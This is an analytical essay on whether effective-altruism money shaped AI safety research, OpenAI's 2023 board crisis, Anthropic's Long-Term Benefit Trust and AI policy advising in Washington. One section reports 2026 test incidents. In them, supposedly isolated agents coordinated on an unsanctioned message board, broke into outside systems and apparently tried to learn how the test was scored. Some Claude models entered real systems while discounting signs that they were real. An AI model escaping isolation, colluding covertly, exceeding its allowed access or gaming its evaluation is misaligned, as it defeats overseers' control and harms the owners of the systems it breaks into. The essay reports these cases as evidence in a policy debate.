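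The co-authorship distances between researchers are better evidence of a divide. Chains of up to five co-author links connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are assigned at random. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so the ethics field is itself scattered.

The study contains no funding data, and differences in training, methods and conferences could produce the same divide without any donors. One could look for displacement by checking whether the authors who published in both fields moved from ethics to safety soon after a grant.

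Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found instead that safety papers had grown more like the average ethics paper, while ethics papers had not moved toward safety. They compared 1,770 papers from the two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of which came from the websites of AI companies and safety groups. They used a language model to score how similar the titles and abstracts were in each year.

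This is weak evidence against the idea that money is diverting ethics research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. Their ethics sample also comes entirely from ethics conferences, so a researcher who gave up ethics for safety would no longer appear in it. Losing such researchers would matter because safety research barely covers some of the subjects they would leave behind, such as software that manages workers, the environmental harm caused by AI, and people's ability to appeal an automated decision.

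AI safety and AI ethics are both small fields. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at about 2% of all AI research. At the twelve conferences Roytburg and Miller studied, safety and ethics together account for 6.3% of papers. There are many more careers in making AI more capable than in AI ethics, so a student who chooses safety is more likely to have turned down a capabilities career than an ethics one.

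### What safety research is about

Two 2025 studies seem to disagree about how much safety research deals with present problems. One of them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs that make AI systems fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior by AI agents and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the field is much broader than its association with extinction suggests.

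The review covers a different literature from the one the critics complain about. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". Their search ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints, along with LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many EA-linked researchers publish. The review counts a paper on classifying images with faulty labels as safety research, but no critic has accused EA donors of overfunding that kind of work. The review does show that people worked on safe AI for reasons unconnected with EA, which is a good argument against treating "safety" as the name of one movement.

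In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six leading American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They then searched all the papers for high-stakes uses and risks of deployed systems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found 67 such papers among 1,527 from companies, or 4%. Only six of the company papers dealt with behavioral effects such as persuasion and flattery, and none covered addiction or the attachments people form to chatbots. By then, families were suing Character.AI over bots they said had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

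The 4% figure leaves out some work on present harms because the search terms did not include bias or discrimination. Strauss and colleagues counted that work separately and found that universities now do nearly all of it. Even so, only 6% of the university papers covered the high-stakes areas. Academics have no product to protect, so profit can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues point to limited access, since companies keep the records of how people use their systems and outsiders rarely see them.

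The two studies can be reconciled because much safety research tests existing models in a laboratory before release. This work is concrete, which is consistent with the first study, but it reveals little about what happens to users after release, which is the criticism made in the second. The agenda claim contrasts speculative risks with present harms, and this large body of research doesn't clearly fit either category. The claim also depends on how safety research is defined. Under the broadest definition considered in *What Is AI Safety?*, ethics research is a kind of safety research, so safety research could hardly displace it.

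Neither study's funding explains its conclusion. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the early Anthropic investor Eric Schmidt and his wife, supported the first. The second is sharply critical of Anthropic, even though it had support from the Omidyar Network, which bought Anthropic shares in 2024.

### Profit and better models as rival explanations

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps in company research on both commercial incentives and "x-risk ideology". Their evidence for the ideology is that research on alignment and testing grew partly out of writing about existential risk. Their counts cannot separate the two causes, but Google DeepMind produced 969 of the 1,527 company papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic together produced 126. The 4% figure therefore mostly reflects research at Google, where EA donors have far less influence than shareholders do. A critic could answer that OpenAI's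 and Anthropic's safety papers each attract more citations than those of any university in the sample, so these two labs may set an agenda that others follow.

The topics that companies avoid are more telling. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They single out three neglected approaches that companies have little incentive to pursue:

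- training models to misbehave on purpose so that researchers can study how misbehavior arises
- studying the risks when many AI systems interact
- designing systems whose safety developers can prove mathematically

People who fear losing control of AI want more research on all three topics, so the labs should have covered them well if EA beliefs set their agendas. Commercial incentives fit the pattern better. Teaching a chatbot to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, while a study of whether teenagers become dependent on it could become evidence in a lawsuit.

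Former OpenAI staff told Transformer about the same pressure. One recalled an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal employees who checked papers for anything unflattering, which discouraged people from starting projects they might not be able to publish. Another said that researchers needed much less evidence to publish claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides. These are individual recollections, published by an outlet with an EA-linked funder, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that labs encourage research on catastrophe because fear is good for business.

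Better models could also explain the growth of safety research. Nobody could study how to jailbreak a capable chatbot, or get it to break its safety rules, until such chatbots existed. The combined number of safety and ethics papers doubled between 2022 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund. If EA money had been the main cause, losing such a large donor should have slowed the growth. This evidence is at most suggestive, because Open Philanthropy kept giving and the conferences were also expanding.

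Interest in safety was rising before ChatGPT too. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 68% of the machine learning researchers surveyed wanted the field to give safety more priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The two surveys may have defined safety differently, and the later one defined it broadly enough to include making systems "more robust". Improving technology or years of EA advocacy could explain the rise.

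EA money probably made the most difference to the specialist nonprofits and training programs, which had few other funders. It explains much less about what the companies publish, and they publish the most influential papers.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

A related complaint is that stories about AI catastrophe draw public attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. They then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious each outcome would be.

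Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm.

One result favored the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Overall, the experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines once does not distract people from immediate harms, but they are less informative about the effect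 of years of news coverage.

The result doesn't apply to grants or laboratories. People can start worrying about extinction without worrying any less about bias, but money a foundation spends on one problem can't be spent on the other, and the same is true of a researcher's time. Funding decisions also don't follow public opinion, because a few donors and research directors make them and could neglect present harms even if every voter ranked those harms first.

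### Whether the risks are still speculative

The word "speculative" has become harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In August, the evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

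Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. The company's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), says that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

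Safety researchers had written for years about systems that exploit their scoring rules, escape their test environments or act together in ways nobody planned. Early spending on those subjects now looks like foresight. Transformer points out that METR has staff from EA-linked organizations, but critics can't dismiss the incidents on that ground, because the companies admitted them despite the embarrassment.

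The step from these break-ins to human extinction remains speculative. The agents were pursuing goals people had set for them, and in Anthropic's cases ordinary human error made the break-ins possible. Critics can also fairly say that the incidents support Gebru and Torres's call for systems with defined tasks, since these were general-purpose agents that failed during testing. The safety spending also did not prevent the break-ins, four of which involved models from Anthropic, a company that EA-linked money helped start.

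*Big bang, low bar* answers a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The paper argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a sound reason to fund some work on catastrophe, but it doesn't determine how much to spend or what to do for people whom AI systems are already harming.

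Some spending would serve both purposes. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outside researchers protected access to companies' records of how deployed systems behave. Researchers could use the same records to measure bias, see whether chatbots foster dependence, and catch early signs of catastrophic misuse.

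## Whether board seats and policy funding gave control

The critics claim that EA-linked money brought control over AI beyond the choice of research topics. People with EA ties have held formal positions at OpenAI and Anthropic, and EA donors have paid for advisers in the US government, so there is a record of what they did and whether they achieved what they wanted.

### Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI

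Holden Karnofsky joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the whole organization, as part of the partnership that came with the 2017 grant. He had one vote, could see internal plans and had a say in choosing the chief executive. He left in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic.

OpenAI became far more commercial during those four years. It created a for-profit arm in 2019, took $1 billion from Microsoft, and began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. The Amodeis and several colleagues then left. According to several former employees cited in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the group thought OpenAI's leaders were neglecting safety. Some also said that a personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played a part. Moskovitz also fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more commercial, according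 to the New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine excerpted.

OpenAI doesn't publish its directors' votes. If Karnofsky opposed its shift to a commercial model, he failed to stop it. If he supported the shift, this case doesn't show who would have won a dispute, and his presence on the board gave a commercial lab the approval of the largest AI safety funder.

### Altman's dismissal and return

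In November 2023, two of OpenAI's six directors had clear EA ties. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and by then worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy funded. Tasha McCauley had sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. On 17 November they voted with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

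Formally, the board had almost absolute power. It answered to no shareholders, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote. But Altman returned within days, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

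The directors' aims are harder to establish. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. OpenAI's new board commissioned the review, so it deserves some suspicion, but Toner's account supports its finding. She said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

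The vote is also hard to divide into an EA side and a business side. Toner and McCauley needed both of the other votes, including D'Angelo's. He sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company, which might link him to the EA donors but also to Altman, who had led a $50 million investment in Asana in 2016, according to Politico.

The 2023 fight over Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI is the best test of the claim that board seats gave effective altruists control, because EA-linked directors had the law on their side against a powerful opponent and still lost. The board could remove its chief executive, but it couldn't make the staff stay or keep Microsoft from hiring them.

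OpenAI's board has stronger written powers today. Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has been able to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and its safety committee can halt a model's release. Paul Christiano, a former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. Stokel-Walker notes that Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If the committee halts an important release, it could face the same pressure from staff and investors that the directors faced in 2023.

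### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this corporate form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answer to it. In 2023 the company therefore set up a trust with five seats and gave it the right to elect a growing share of the board.

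| Trustee | Background | On the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative, formerly the charity evaluator GiveWell | since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | RAND, a policy research organization | 2023 to December 2023 |
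| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | former chair of the Federal Reserve | since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | since October 2026 |

The founding trustees fit the critics' account well. Robinson was running EA's main organization, Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, and Politico called Matheny a luminary of the movement. Shah and Bahl came from the evidence-based charity work in which EA began. The company's founders had also helped choose the trustees.

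By the time of the listing, Shah was the only one left. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists him with Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, with one seat empty. None of the three newcomers is a figure in EA, though Fontaine's think tank has received Open Philanthropy money.

The trust's power over the board grew as its EA ties weakened. Its appointees gained a majority on the seven-seat board in April 2026, when Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan became the fourth, three months after Bahl and Robinson had left the trust. Jay Kreps, another appointee, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's appointees then held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. So the founding trustees helped choose some directors,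 but they lost their majority on the trust before its appointees gained one on the board.

Anthropic's listing documents describe two special voting shares with no economic value. One lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other belongs to a company that the seven founders control, and carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use it, its votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

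Anthropic's trustees advise the company and choose directors, but have no authority over daily management or strategy. Existing trustees pick new ones in consultation with the company. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

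Outsiders had trouble checking any of this before the filing. The trust's governing agreement was not public in early October, as loops pointed out. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story in German, reported that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed rules.

The trust's independence has two visible weak points. Cuéllar went straight from overseeing the company to working for it as chief global affairs officer, which Anthropic presented as an ordinary change of job. The other comes from a stock exchange rule. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

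There is no public record of the trustees removing a director or overruling the founders. The trustees and founders may never have disagreed on anything important, or they may have settled their disagreements in private. Until the trustees win or lose an open dispute, the trust is evidence of little beyond who holds formal power.

### What Moskovitz could do

Moskovitz had less formal power than Karnofsky. As an observer on Anthropic's board, he could speak but not vote. By the day of the listing, he was arguing publicly for a slowdown in social media posts and in his statement to the New York Times. The statement did not ask Anthropic to delay its listing.

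Anthropic raised a record sum that week. Keeping his shares would not have helped Moskovitz stop the fundraising, since the founders' special share outvotes all other shareholders combined on general matters. Anthropic could refuse a request to slow down even from the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits.

### Control or failed restraint

One reading of these cases is that a small group held power over AI without answering to anyone. Torres holds a version of this view, describing Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). The other reading is that safety funders gave the labs money and a good reputation and then could not restrain them. Williams (2026) states that position in the title *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*.

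Some safety researchers now sound closer to Williams than to Anthropic, which their community helped build. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September over safety. According to Mowshowitz, the listing documents show that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company will adopt most of the proposed measures for slowing AI development only if the rest of the industry does.

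Anthropic responds that it is leading a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially, which forces competitors to compete on safety too. That could be true even if it satisfied none of the protesters. But it is an argument for trusting the company's judgment, and it doesn't identify anyone outside the company who could overrule the founders if that judgment turned out to be bad.

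The two readings are compatible because starting a company and stopping one take different kinds of power. EA-linked donors helped start Anthropic, but this gave them little control over it once it had other investors. Restraint also can't be said to have failed where nobody attempted it, and only the 2023 dismissal was an open attempt by directors to use formal power against a lab's leader.

How far the first reading holds at Anthropic depends mostly on whether its founders count as effective altruists. Nolan reports that many of the company's early employees came from EA, and eNCA describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days, though he now distances himself from it. If he and his co-founders count, then people from EA control a frontier lab. Either way, a small group controls it and public shareholders can't outvote them, so the critics are right about the concentration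 of power. Their claim that EA money led to it is weaker, because the founders' majority comes from a share created for the listing, when almost all of the company's capital had come from other investors.

### Paid advisers in Washington

In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy paid for a network of AI advisers in Washington. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* quotes the story at length. The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, where they worked on AI. Some appeared to be directly involved in writing bills, and photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum with technology executives.

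Open Philanthropy had also given tens of millions of dollars to AI and biosecurity researchers at think tanks including RAND and CSET. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and another $10 million the next month for biosecurity. Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend both grants. That September he became an Anthropic trustee, so he was directing policy research with an EA funder's money while helping to oversee a company that the resulting policies might regulate.

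The conflict was real but short. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reports that Matheny left the trust in December to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

Politico's most specific example of lobbying involved Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist it called a well-known effective altruist. In April 2023 he emailed several members of the Omidyar Network a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it and his name off the public internet. Policy researchers in Washington commonly share proposals privately, but the request for secrecy makes it harder for voters to see whose ideas their representatives are using.

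AI ethics researchers objected to the proposed rules as well as to how the network operated. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that licensing could lock in the lead of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Moskovitz. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University saw "an agenda to control the development of large language models". Naked Capitalism argued that investors were spreading fear to keep small competitors out. Politico's evidence doesn't establish that motive, but Raji's objection doesn't depend on it, since a rule can protect large companies even if nobody intended it to.

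Open Philanthropy replied that it had no role in selecting Horizon's fellows and did not use the institute to promote particular policies. Its spokesman also said that licensing would burden well-resourced AI companies most. Naked Capitalism called this nonsense, because a large company can more easily absorb the cost of paperwork. Both could be right, depending on the law. Requiring a license of every developer would favor large companies, while requiring one only for the most expensive models would not affect small developers until they tried to build such a model, at which point it might well stop them.

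Paying for congressional fellows is also an old practice. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s, and Politico later reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were helping to fund its AI fellows. That weakens the case that EA's methods are uniquely sinister, but it doesn't make them more accountable. An AI policy debate poorly serves people harmed by a welfare algorithm when some advisers depend on safety donors and others on technology companies.

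The results fall well short of control. Congress did not enact the licensing plan. Politico later reported that RAND helped shape President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which made developers of the most powerful models report to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. EA-linked advisers had won real influence with one administration and lost it at the next election, which is a form of accountability even if RAND's role didn't affect how people voted.

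### New critics in 2026

In their September essay, Torres expected the listing to bring "billions and billions of dollars" to EA. Much of the essay is about how the movement's leaders handled earlier wealth. Torres writes that Effective Ventures secretly bought a mansion in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million, and that most members found out only because Torres tweeted about it. This matters for accountability because members could hardly object to a purchase they didn't know about. The forecast is less certain, since most recipients of the Anthropic money are still undecided.

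Writing on the day of the listing, Williams argued that EA has become too close to AI companies and too open to "handing the future to AI", and he wants humanists to take the lead instead. Torres has a similar worry about closeness, but Williams wants more effective opposition to the industry, which he thinks EA can no longer provide.

The Trump administration attacked effective altruism from the opposite direction. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president, accused EA-linked groups of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. A White House memo said the movement preferred saving "shrimp over families", a jab at its interest in animal welfare. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) collects similar attacks from the Pentagon, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint about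 "sanctimonious rhetoric" and a post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Forlini attributes the timing to the administration's desire to avoid regulating AI, which it feared would make the country lose ground to China and hurt a stock market that AI companies had lifted. Discrediting EA was a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. EA was also an easy target because about 70% of its members leaned left in a 2024 survey, and Moskovitz is one of the country's biggest Democratic donors.

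Robinson, an Anthropic trustee until January, answered that EA's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret, and that the movement could explain itself better. Others at an EA conference in October said EA was a set of values with no leader or single position. That is a fair reply to talk of a cartel, but it doesn't address AI safety's dependence on one large donor.

These critics can all object to EA because its supporters helped start a frontier lab and also fund many of the people who want to regulate frontier labs. Torres and Williams object mainly to EA's role in starting the lab, while Sacks objects mainly to its funding of people who want regulation. An opponent of regulation could share Raji's fear that licensing would protect the leading companies, but she wants government to deal with the harms AI is already causing, while Sacks wants it to regulate less.

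These critics' remedies would therefore work against each other. If EA donors withdrew from Washington, Sacks would face fewer advocates of regulation, but Gebru and Torres would be no closer to an industry that builds systems for defined tasks. The people protesting against Anthropic want restrictions that would require the kind of government power the White House is resisting. The attacks on EA have not calmed the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity.
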